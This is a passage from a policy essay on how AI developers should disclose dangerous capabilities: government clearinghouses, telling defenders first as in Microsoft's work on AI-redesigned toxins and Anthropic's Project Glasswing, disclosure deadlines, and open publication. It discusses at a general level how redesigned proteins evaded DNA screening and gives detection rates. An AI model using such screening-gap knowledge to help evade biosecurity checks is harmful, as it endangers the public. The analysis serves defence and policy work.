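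But the timetable is tight. The scenario assumes that many more people could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, and laboratory checks take time and carry their own risks. The researchers also left open whether the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services would lead. If the lead agency learns of its responsibility only when it receives the report, it will have already lost some of the warning time.

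### What a capability report contains

A good report lets an agency judge the danger without helping anyone who steals the report. Kraprayoon and colleagues list six kinds of information to include. The table illustrates them with a report from a fictional company, Northfield AI, whose model can find office heating systems that still use their factory passwords.

| Information | Invented example |
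|---|---|
| Name and address of the developer | Northfield AI, Denver |
| Identity of the model | Harrier 3, test version of 4 January |
| Sensitivity of the report | For the coordinator, CISA and makers of heating controls only, until 1 April |
| Dangerous-capability tests, their results and scale, and who took part | In a simulation of 200 office buildings, the model found 171 of the 180 controllers with factory passwords. Our staff, using ordinary scanning tools, found 64 in the same time. We ran the test three times, and an outside evaluator repeated it once. Tests of four other cyber skills showed no marked change. |
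| Present and planned safeguards, including a response plan | Twelve employees can use the model. After release, only customers who prove that they manage a building will be able to run these scans. If the model leaks, we will phone CISA within an hour. |
| Computing power used in training, and where | About 2 × 10²⁶ operations over 70 days, on 40,000 chips at one cloud provider in Ohio |

The computing details help an agency estimate how soon someone else could train a similar model. The list should also include a comparison with ordinary scanning tools, because without it CISA can't tell how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

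A defender would also want to know what the finder is asking for and when the news will become public. Northfield might ask the makers of heating controls to contact customers who have never changed their passwords, and say that it plans to release the model on 1 April. An agency with a hundred other reports has little reason to start with this one if it doesn't include a date.

Kraprayoon and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods. Competitors would pay for these details, and a hostile state could use them to build its own version. The coordinator would also withhold some information, since a heating company doesn't need the testers' names or the full response plan.

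These limits partly answer the worry about leaks. Moussouris called Gold Eagle's store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software projects. A database of capability reports should be less useful to a thief, because a report can describe what a model does without giving instructions. A thief who stole Northfield's report would learn that people forget to change passwords, but also which company's model was worth stealing and how few people guarded it. The database would therefore still need very strong protection.

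### Who should be the coordinator

IAPS wanted an office with technical expertise, good contacts in government and industry, independence and excellent security, but conceded that there was no obvious choice. Kraprayoon and colleagues settled on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. In 2024 the bureau was already receiving developers' reports, understood AI chips and knew the large cloud companies. It stopped receiving those reports when the 2023 order ended. A company might also hesitate to describe a dangerous model to an office that could later penalise it for breaking export rules.

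CAISI doesn't have that problem, because its parent body, NIST, is not a regulator, and developers already work with it. But the informal reporting to the White House that ABC News described makes its independence doubtful. Rosen and Covino want Congress to establish the centre in law and give it at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. With that legal status and funding, it would be a better place to send capability reports than the export bureau.

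A body outside government could start without waiting for a new law and might hire more easily. IAPS's fallback was an organisation like CERT/CC. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could serve as the security agencies' point of contact with its member companies. The forum would suit a developer that wanted to warn its peers, but not an outside researcher reporting a problem with a member's model, because the forum is that member's own trade association. IAPS preferred a government office, partly because some reports would concern national security and need strict protection.

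Two proposals from 2026 rely more on the intelligence agencies. Rosen and Covino would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for information on AI risks, with CAISI supplying what it learns from companies and outside testers. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls for a new AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and the government would exchange secret information. Companies would report findings about their models and signs of suspicious use, and the government would tell them what it knew about people seeking weapons, to help them design better tests and filters.

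Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, would start with biology, where no established channel exists. The proposal followed the government's decision in June 2026, made without any agreed procedure, to have Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days. Hersman would try to win back companies' trust by barring regulators and the police from using the centre's data against them and by letting companies help run it. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence itself.

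The fusion centre addresses a weakness in the 2024 plan, under which most finders would fill in an online form. As with Anthropic's nuclear tests, it may take classified knowledge to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. But security clearances are slow, and in the United States they go almost entirely to citizens, while AI companies employ many people from abroad. Hersman would therefore rely on a small group of cleared experts and on less secret versions of each document. This would leave much of a company's safety team unable to see why the government was worried. For most cyber findings, this seems an unnecessary burden. Rosen and Covino's division of labour looks more practical. CAISI would receive ordinary reports, and the intelligence agencies would join in when a report touched on their secrets.

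Legal protection also varies by field. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but a company with a biological finding would need protection from another source. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warned in early September that the act would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it.

A single clearinghouse, whichever office ran it, could become a single point of failure. If it lost its staff or its political support, reports would sit unread while their senders assumed that someone was dealing with them. IAPS responded by treating the clearinghouse as a minimum, so a developer that knew the right person at the health department could still phone them directly. This makes the system sturdier, but every report that bypasses the clearinghouse leaves it with a less complete picture,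 and giving one office a complete picture was one of the main reasons for having it.

So far, people who find security flaws have gained more places to report them, rather than a single one. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have each started a coordination project. CISA has moved its reports to a new platform, but the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* says users may still contact the centre through the old one. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, doubts that anyone will think of Gold Eagle as the first place to report a flaw, and sees it as a place to take flaws that need national coordination.

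The same test could apply to capabilities. Reporting to the government first helps most when a model threatens many sectors at once, or when it isn't obvious who could fix the problem. To attract such reports, a clearinghouse would have to show that it speeds up the response. Moussouris has urged the Treasury to record a baseline for Gold Eagle now, because without one nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle helped.

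## The case for telling the defenders who can fix the problem first

It is often obvious who could fix the problem. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox, and a DNA synthesis company that can't recognise a toxin gene can adopt better screening software. Some people therefore think a finder should contact these defenders first. The finder would limit access to the dangerous model or result until the defenders had fixed the problem, and would meanwhile tell governments without waiting for governments to act.

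The main advantage of telling defenders first is speed. A system's owner can test a finding on the system itself and change it without anyone's permission, while a clearinghouse has to read the report and work out where to send it. Direct contact can also limit how many people learn of the finding. But the finder decides who counts as a defender, and may know only some of them. Microsoft has tried this approach on a large scale in biology, and Anthropic has done so in software.

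### The Paraphrase Project

In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that people could use freely available AI protein-design tools to disguise a known toxin. DNA synthesis companies make genes to order, and their software compares each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. The software might miss a redesigned gene that could still produce something dangerous. Horvitz and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, tested this on computers, using variants of the poison ricin.

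The researchers went straight to the companies. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two of them, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and says that the researchers worked with the companies' chief executives and chief scientists to test the screening. The screening missed virtually all of the sequences, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, which counts four companies in this first test. The US government heard at about the same time. At a workshop at the University of Washington that October, the National Security Council's biosecurity lead, Greg McKelvey, saw the paper and advised the researchers not to distribute it.

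The researchers then brought in people who could write a fix, starting with Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. They consulted Microsoft's security staff and modelled their response on how emergency teams handle newly discovered software flaws. When Beal asked whom they could safely tell, they reasoned that they could include anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Such people would learn little they couldn't soon find out themselves, and they were also the most likely to be able to help.

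When *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025, Microsoft reported that the team had worked quietly for ten months on a patch, which then went to DNA synthesis companies worldwide. Almost two years had passed since the first internal report, nearly eight times the usual 90-day embargo for a software flaw.

In the full study, the researchers tested more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Before the patches, some of the screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that after the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer models predicted were most likely to work. About 3% of those variants still got through on average, and some tools may have missed more.

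A variant that passes the screening may not be a working toxin. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) cites laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the patched software. The paper's own study tested whether four patched tools could also recognise short pieces of redesigned genes. Two did well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code), the length that US guidance called for screening tools to handle by October 2026. The third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, although newer versions of both did better.

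The tools still differed a lot at that length, with scores from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A DNA company's safety thus depends partly on which product it buys. All four tools also became less reliable as the designs grew less like the natural protein, so a much better design tool could defeat this kind of screening altogether. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it resembles, is not yet ready for use.

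Wittmann and Horvitz's team did not post the data from the follow-up study, which record how each tool handled each fragment. Researchers must apply for access to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva. IBBIS is not fully independent, since one of its staff helped write both papers. But under this arrangement, neither Microsoft nor the companies whose weaknesses the data describe decide who gets access, and other scientists can check the work without the details becoming public.

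The project went well partly because a handful of organisations wrote much of the software that checked DNA orders. Anyone could already download the protein design tools, so nobody could withdraw them. But a person who wanted to use one to make a toxin would normally still have to order DNA. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) calls DNA synthesis a choke point for this reason.

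### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's list of defenders in April 2026 was far longer. OpenAI had already held back a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in steps, but Anthropic also gave organisations that could use Claude Mythos Preview for repairs access to it. These partners could search their own code, which Anthropic might never have seen, and fix what they found without waiting for Anthropic to send a report.

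In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Critics have called announcements like these marketing, but outsiders can inspect Mozilla's repairs because Firefox is open source.

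At first, the partners reported findings to Anthropic but could share little outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. A company that found a weakness in a widely used component could not freely warn others who relied on it. Anthropic loosened the rules in May. A spokeswoman said the partners themselves had first asked for confidentiality, Tech Brew reported. Their caution is understandable, since few companies want the public to know how many security flaws their products have, but it limited the benefit to everyone else.

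On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered industries poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic still would not release the model to everyone, because it believed that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had limited time to use their lead.

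The company's account of its dealings with government is much vaguer. It held talks with US officials around the April launch, and it mentions "several weeks of close collaboration" with the government and others before the June expansion. The June announcement doesn't name an agency or date any briefing, so an outsider can't tell whether officials heard before the partners did, or what they heard. Ten days later, the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a way around their safeguards that the company considered narrow. Hersman notes that the two sides had no shared set of facts to argue from. A developer that means to tell governments alongside the defenders probably needs to give officials a written report with evidence they can check, as the IAPS plan would require.

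### More flaws than people can repair

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, and it reports the results on a public dashboard. The May figures come from Alan Coopersmith, a contributor to the oss-security mailing list, who quoted them from the dashboard at the time. The November figures come directly from the dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
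|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received six to seven new reports for every flaw they were known to have patched.

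The figures make the repair rate look somewhat worse than it is. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them in that form, so some of the reported flaws may not be real. But the dashboard leaves out possible flaws that haven't yet reached maintainers. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six. The firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, of which 1,862 had gone on to maintainers by this route. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, but Anthropic says many real flaws were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

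Skipping the human review would mostly move the work to the maintainers. By the May progress report, reviewers had looked at 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They judged 91% to be real but only 62% to be serious. In April, Anthropic had reported close agreement on severity for a smaller sample. A volunteer who trusted the model's ratings would have dropped other work for many bugs that could wait. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down.

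Repairs go much faster when people are fixing their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to its business customers, they used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws reported to them. The business customers had paid staff who knew the code and didn't have to write to a stranger and wait for an answer, which Anthropic says is a large part of the explanation. A developer who wants to help defenders may do more good by giving them the model, and people to help run it, than by sending them a longer list of bugs.

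Other finders are also adding to the number of flaws that need fixing. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

### How long to wait for a repair

Anthropic and Google are both giving maintainers less time to fix flaws, even though so many remain unpatched. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its standard deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that when one model can find a flaw, someone else running another model is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months. This has already happened. The security firm VulnCheck found that maintainers had patched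 some flaws before Anthropic reported them, and that a company called AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report.

Project Zero will move in stages to a 30-day deadline for every flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The software companies it consulted warned that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also feared that their staff would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more dangerous ones reported by others, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they were sure to miss. Silvanovich took these objections as a reason to shorten the deadline gradually.

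OpenAI still has no fixed deadline for publishing software flaws. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually waits for the software owner's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the owner doesn't answer or is unlikely to act. It can also report the flaw to CISA or a similar body, either as well as or instead of the owner.

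The table compares these rules with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | No fixed limit |
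| If a patch comes early | Full details generally follow 30 days after the patch | Details still appear on the original date | Usually waits for consent |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if a fix is under way | Rare exceptions, five in 12 years | Case by case |

The two companies with deadlines disagree about whether the worst flaws should have shorter ones. Anthropic gives less time for them, which encourages maintainers to start with them. Silvanovich replies, in effect, that a flaw's severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely the attacker is to find it. The companies also disagree about withholding details after a patch is released. Anthropic withholds the full details for a while to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero no longer allows extra time for this,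 because AI can help an attacker work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and a delay may give users a false sense of safety.

Project Zero's rule seems reasonable for a large company, which can hire more engineers if it keeps missing deadlines, but a volunteer can't do that. For small projects, Anthropic's promise to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a large batch of reports probably matters more than the number of days allowed for each flaw. OpenAI's policy is the easiest on volunteers, but it also gives a slow company little reason to hurry, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a flaw has gone unpublished for a good reason.

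Anthropic has found its own deadlines hard to keep. In November 2026 it had still not published serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, and it gave them another 30 days. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Maintainers won't repair flaws faster under shorter deadlines unless they also get help. Anthropic says it will include a patch with its reports where it can, and it offers maintainers free scanning and access to its models.

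### When nobody can close the hole

A developer that tells the owner first may not get an answer. By early November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, which left more than 1,400 without a known reply. Under the new policy, Anthropic will aim to take a serious or minor flaw to an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not responded within 15 days. Even a developer that prefers direct contact therefore needs something like a clearinghouse as a fallback.

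Anthropic makes an exception to its deadlines for flaws in technical standards that many products share, because everyone who uses the standard may have to change their software. It makes another for critical infrastructure, where installing a patch can be slow and difficult. Whoever finds the flaw can still warn the people affected, but has to agree on a timetable with them case by case.

Telling the defenders first is harder when the danger is a capability rather than a flaw in a product. The Paraphrase team could treat a worrying capability as a flaw in screening software and fix the flaw. But suppose a chatbot gives a novice good advice on planning a biological attack. Its developer can restrict the chatbot, but there may be no product outside the company to patch. DNA synthesis companies could watch for certain orders and hospitals could prepare for certain symptoms, and each would need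 a different part of the warning. The developer would then do better to tell a government coordinator first, if there is one that can act, or at least on the same day as it tells the companies it knows.

It is also harder to say when restricted access to a model should end. An embargo on a software flaw can end once most users have installed the patch. Project Glasswing had no comparable endpoint, since the model could keep finding new flaws. Anthropic tied general release to better safeguards, which were at least under its control, rather than to the state of the world's software.

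### Who gets early access

By choosing its first partners, Anthropic also decided which companies would get a powerful new tool before their competitors. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. All eleven are based in the United States, and all but the Linux Foundation are large companies.

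There is a good argument for telling these organisations first, because they make software and equipment that billions of people use. A repair at Apple or Microsoft protects many small businesses that could never have run the model themselves. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. The argument is weaker for a company that mainly uses software rather than makes it. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which helped the bank and its customer but not rival banks without the model.

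A paper from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that developers should not make these choices alone. It warns that no company knows all the technology that power grids, factories and telephone networks depend on, so private selection will leave whole sectors exposed. Excluded companies will also wonder whether they lost out because of risk or because they lacked the right contacts. The paper compares the present situation to the early years of vulnerability disclosure, before finders and software makers had agreed on common rules, and proposes "Responsible Advanced Access", a public framework that would answer five questions:

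- **Who is eligible?** The paper favours organisations whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is likely to yield important findings. Both the criteria and the application process would be public.
- **What must participants do?** They would have to keep the model secure, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with others in their sector.
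- **Who goes first?** Access would widen in phases, so that participants could sort and begin to repair the first findings before more people had the model.
- **Who coordinates?** The paper suggests existing American bodies, such as the councils that bring together companies in each sector, the agencies responsible for those sectors, or groups that NIST convenes.
- **Who sets the rules?** Someone would have to define misuse in advance, along with its consequences and who would enforce them.

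All four authors work for Comcast, a large American communications company, and two of them hold posts on the communications sector's council, one of the kinds of body they want involved. They have an obvious interest in the answer. Their point about neglected sectors is still sound, and Anthropic's June expansion supports it, since communications was one of the industries the company said its first group had not covered well.

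Anthropic has met some of these demands. It has described the kind of organisation it wants, and since the spring it has let security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions. But it has not published full criteria that a rejected organisation could use to check the decision. Publishing them would take little effort and would not help an attacker, because the rules for choosing partners don't explain how to exploit a flaw.

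Public criteria would not necessarily favour smaller organisations. A test based on how much harm an organisation's failure would cause still puts the largest first, and a volunteer who maintains obscure but widely used code would have to show how many products depend on it to qualify. The paper acknowledges that participation costs money and suggests that governments may need to pay for some repairs. But all the coordinating bodies it names are American, so a foreign water company would still depend on the developer to invite it.

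## The case for open publication

Anthropic picked its own early partners, and any developer that does this leaves out most of the people who could use the warning. Advocates of open publication would rather tell everyone. They think that a system earns trust by surviving attacks that anyone is free to attempt, and that secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed, because adversaries will find the same results anyway. They also point out that outsiders can't check a private warning, so a hospital that hears of a new danger from an AI company has to take the company's word for it.

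Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, gives a recent version of this view in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published in *Fortune* in December 2026. She wrote it after AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. She argues that people should trust encryption because it has withstood serious attacks, and that a lack of known attacks proves little. She welcomes AI as a new way to test encryption, and doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories.

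Goldwasser calls responsible disclosure "essential" when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially when people need time to assess it and respond. She also welcomes closer work with national security agencies, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Her position on timing is close to that of the software researchers who publish after an embargo. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

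### Why cryptographers publish attacks

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured a description of it. The modern version of his principle is that a system should stay safe even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a cipher works, so its design will probably leak, and replacing it can take years, while a user can replace a leaked key in minutes. Designers therefore publish the design and invite other experts to break it before anyone depends on it.

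*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how NIST chooses encryption standards through public competitions. Entrants must publish full descriptions of their systems, and anyone may attack them. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that resists quantum computers, before it could become a standard. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) explains that Anthropic followed the same custom in July 2026, when it published two attacks that its Mythos model had found. One was on a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard.

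Public demonstrations can also convince people who have ignored warnings. Companies and governments used to release supposedly anonymous records, such as Netflix viewing histories, even though some experts doubted their anonymity. Hall, Mundahl and Park credit the change in practice to researchers who showed that they could identify people in the data.

Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for a DNA synthesis company whose screening works only while nobody knows its gaps, but it doesn't settle what to do about AI. It concerns how to design a system, and publishing an attack before the flaw is fixed can still hurt the millions of people who already use a system. The principle also relies on a secret key that can be changed if it leaks, and a chatbot that gives good advice on poisons has no such key.

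### What public deadlines achieved

For more than a decade, the researchers at Google's Project Zero let software companies decide when to publish details of security flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then began to publish details after 90 days, whether or not the company had fixed the flaw. By July 2025, companies had missed the deadline for only 95 of 2,131 flaws (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). One company responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

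The team compared these companies with their own past, and the companies may have improved for other reasons too. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides independent evidence. It estimated that publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), found that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The data are more than twenty years old, and the flaws that became public may have differed from those that did not. The researchers also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that a trusted coordinator can speed up repairs too.

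Project Zero also normally refuses to share early details of a flaw with other affected organisations. When people have shared reports this way, the team has seen more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who may take part. These problems are reasons to be wary of any private circle of defenders, including those that AI companies have set up.

### Models that anyone can download

Some advocates apply the same reasoning to AI models and want developers to publish the weights, so that anyone can run and study them. An early dispute over this arose when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published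 a similar model without staging its release, he acknowledged the dangers but saw them as a reason for openness. As in security research, he wrote, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible", because researchers need them to expose malicious uses and guard against them.

Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was pointless. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that people could learn to recognise such text. The team published the code immediately and the weights of the largest version several months later.

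The students were right about GPT-2, which was small by today's standards, but very few organisations could copy the strongest models of 2026. Those that can may need only months, but in the meantime a criminal gang can't download a model whose weights are secret. Open weights let any researcher test a model without its owner's permission, but they also let an attacker remove its safeguards.

### Testing the argument on AI

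Shevlane and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, thought that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking that they applied to AI. They proposed weighing how much a publication would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, which might justify publication even when it somewhat weakens security.

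Publication does little harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider every likely attacker, because publication can help a fraudster even if a hostile state may not need it. They reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, the result gets published even when all of them would have preferred to withhold it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

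Attackers must also be able to understand the research and supply whatever it leaves out. Publication most helps people who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". The form of the release changes who belongs to this group. A new idea mainly helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who couldn't afford to train a model. AI has probably enlarged this group in software security. Project Zero used to argue that its reports gave attackers little help, because turning one into a working attack took much more work. The AI model Mythos Preview has since done much of that work for known Firefox flaws.

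How much publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether a fix exists. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, where one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. For some dangers, knowledge of the attack hardly helps the defence at all. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of plans for a uranium centrifuge, which don't help anyone build a better bunker.

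A fix protects people only once it reaches them. A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, but a faulty lock has to be replaced on every door. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be misused mostly to exploit social habits, which change even more slowly than locks. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would. They wrote this before AI models could find thousands of software flaws, which people can patch.

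### A bug, a biological tool and a persuasion technique

The table applies these factors to three imagined findings. The last row shows what a developer could reasonably publish in each case.

| | Bug in a popular web browser | Greatly improved tool for designing proteins | Technique that makes chatbots much more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Probably, with a similar AI model | A state might, but a small group probably couldn't | Large propaganda operations might, but most fraudsters wouldn't |
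| Who could use it? | Anyone with some skill and a good AI model | Mainly people with laboratory skills | Almost anyone with a chatbot |
| Is there a fix? | Yes, usually a complete one | Better DNA screening helps, and a vaccine might | Only partial ones |
| How fast would the fix spread? | Days or weeks, through automatic updates | Months for screening, perhaps years for a vaccine | Slowly, if people have to change their habits |
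| What to publish | Full details after the patch | The gap in screening after its repair, but not the weights | The size of the effect, but not the technique |

The case for publishing the browser bug depends on the patch. If the same bug were in a hospital pump that is hard to update, or in a project whose only maintainer had stopped responding, full details would help attackers for much longer. Publication might still be right, since users could then disconnect the pump or stop using the program, but a warning without the details would also let them do that.

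Whether to publish the biological tool depends on what an attacker would still need to turn a design into an attack. Microsoft's researchers could publish in *Science* because DNA synthesis companies already had the patch for their screening software. If someone could make a dangerous virus without ordering DNA, better screening would not help, and defenders would need a vaccine or a treatment. Scientists have still not produced an HIV vaccine after decades of work. In that case, publishing the tool would help attackers, and defenders might not be able to develop the protection they needed.

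Persuasion is the hardest of the three to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People need to be able to trust a familiar voice, so nobody can remove this weakness. A bank can still protect all its customers by requiring a second confirmation before it sends money, but no similar check protects voters from believing a persuasive message. The bank would benefit from knowing how strong the new technique was, but it would not need instructions for using it.

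Detection is a limited defence. When Grover's developers removed the articles their detector could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. A system for detecting artificial voices would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. The largest online platforms employ AI researchers who could discover a new technique themselves, so they would gain less from its publication than a small charity or a local newspaper would. Telling everyone to be suspicious could also make people doubt true information.

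### Publishing the danger without the method

A developer can disclose that a danger exists, and how large it is, without explaining how to produce it. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of something similar. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the affected product, the company responsible and the date by which it would publish the details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, called it "an alert, not a blueprint". He wanted to reach companies that build on other companies' products, such as a phone maker that may not know its chip supplier has a fix ready.

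AI has made even a short alert riskier. Project Zero used to reason that knowing a bug existed in one part of Android was no real help to an attacker, since all complex software has bugs. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes a programmer who found that AI agents could locate an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. The name of a large product reveals less than that, but the name of a small program might narrow the search enough for an agent to find the bug.

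This approach suits cryptography better, because people can start replacing an encryption method without knowing how to break it. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) cited Goldwasser's defence of continued research. The two companies said the weaknesses they had found were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newest standards, but kept their methods secret.

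A statement of this kind has to include the size of the danger, or readers will guess. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes the alarm that rumours had caused in the preceding days and explains that progress on the mathematical problem behind an encryption method does not necessarily break the method. Outsiders still can't check the companies' claims. Google had tried to solve this problem for its quantum findings with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a result without revealing it, but *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* (Bischoff) reports that the secrecy backfired.

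### When several people hold a secret

Withholding a method works only while everyone who knows it keeps quiet. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why even well-meaning people release such information too often. Each person who holds it has to estimate whether release would do more good than harm, and if any of them can publish alone, it takes only one who is too optimistic for the information to get out.

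This risk grows quickly with the number of people who could publish. Suppose that release would be harmful, and that each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly believing otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 5% for one person, about 40% for ten people and about 92% for fifty. The risk grows more slowly when people share information and training, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

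Bostrom and his colleagues concluded that people in this position should hesitate to act alone. They could discuss the question and accept the group's decision, or leave it to someone with the authority to decide. Failing that, each of them should treat the others' silence as evidence against publishing. This favours using a clearinghouse over letting each researcher who knows decide separately.

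A rule that everyone must agree has the opposite fault, because the most reluctant person, who may work for the company whose product is faulty, can keep a finding secret indefinitely. Project Zero's researchers had this problem when they let software companies choose the publication date, and they solved it with a fixed deadline that took the choice away from both sides. A developer that finds a dangerous capability could similarly promise to publish the size of the danger on a set date and let an outside panel decide what to do about the method.

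## The case for making reports a legal duty

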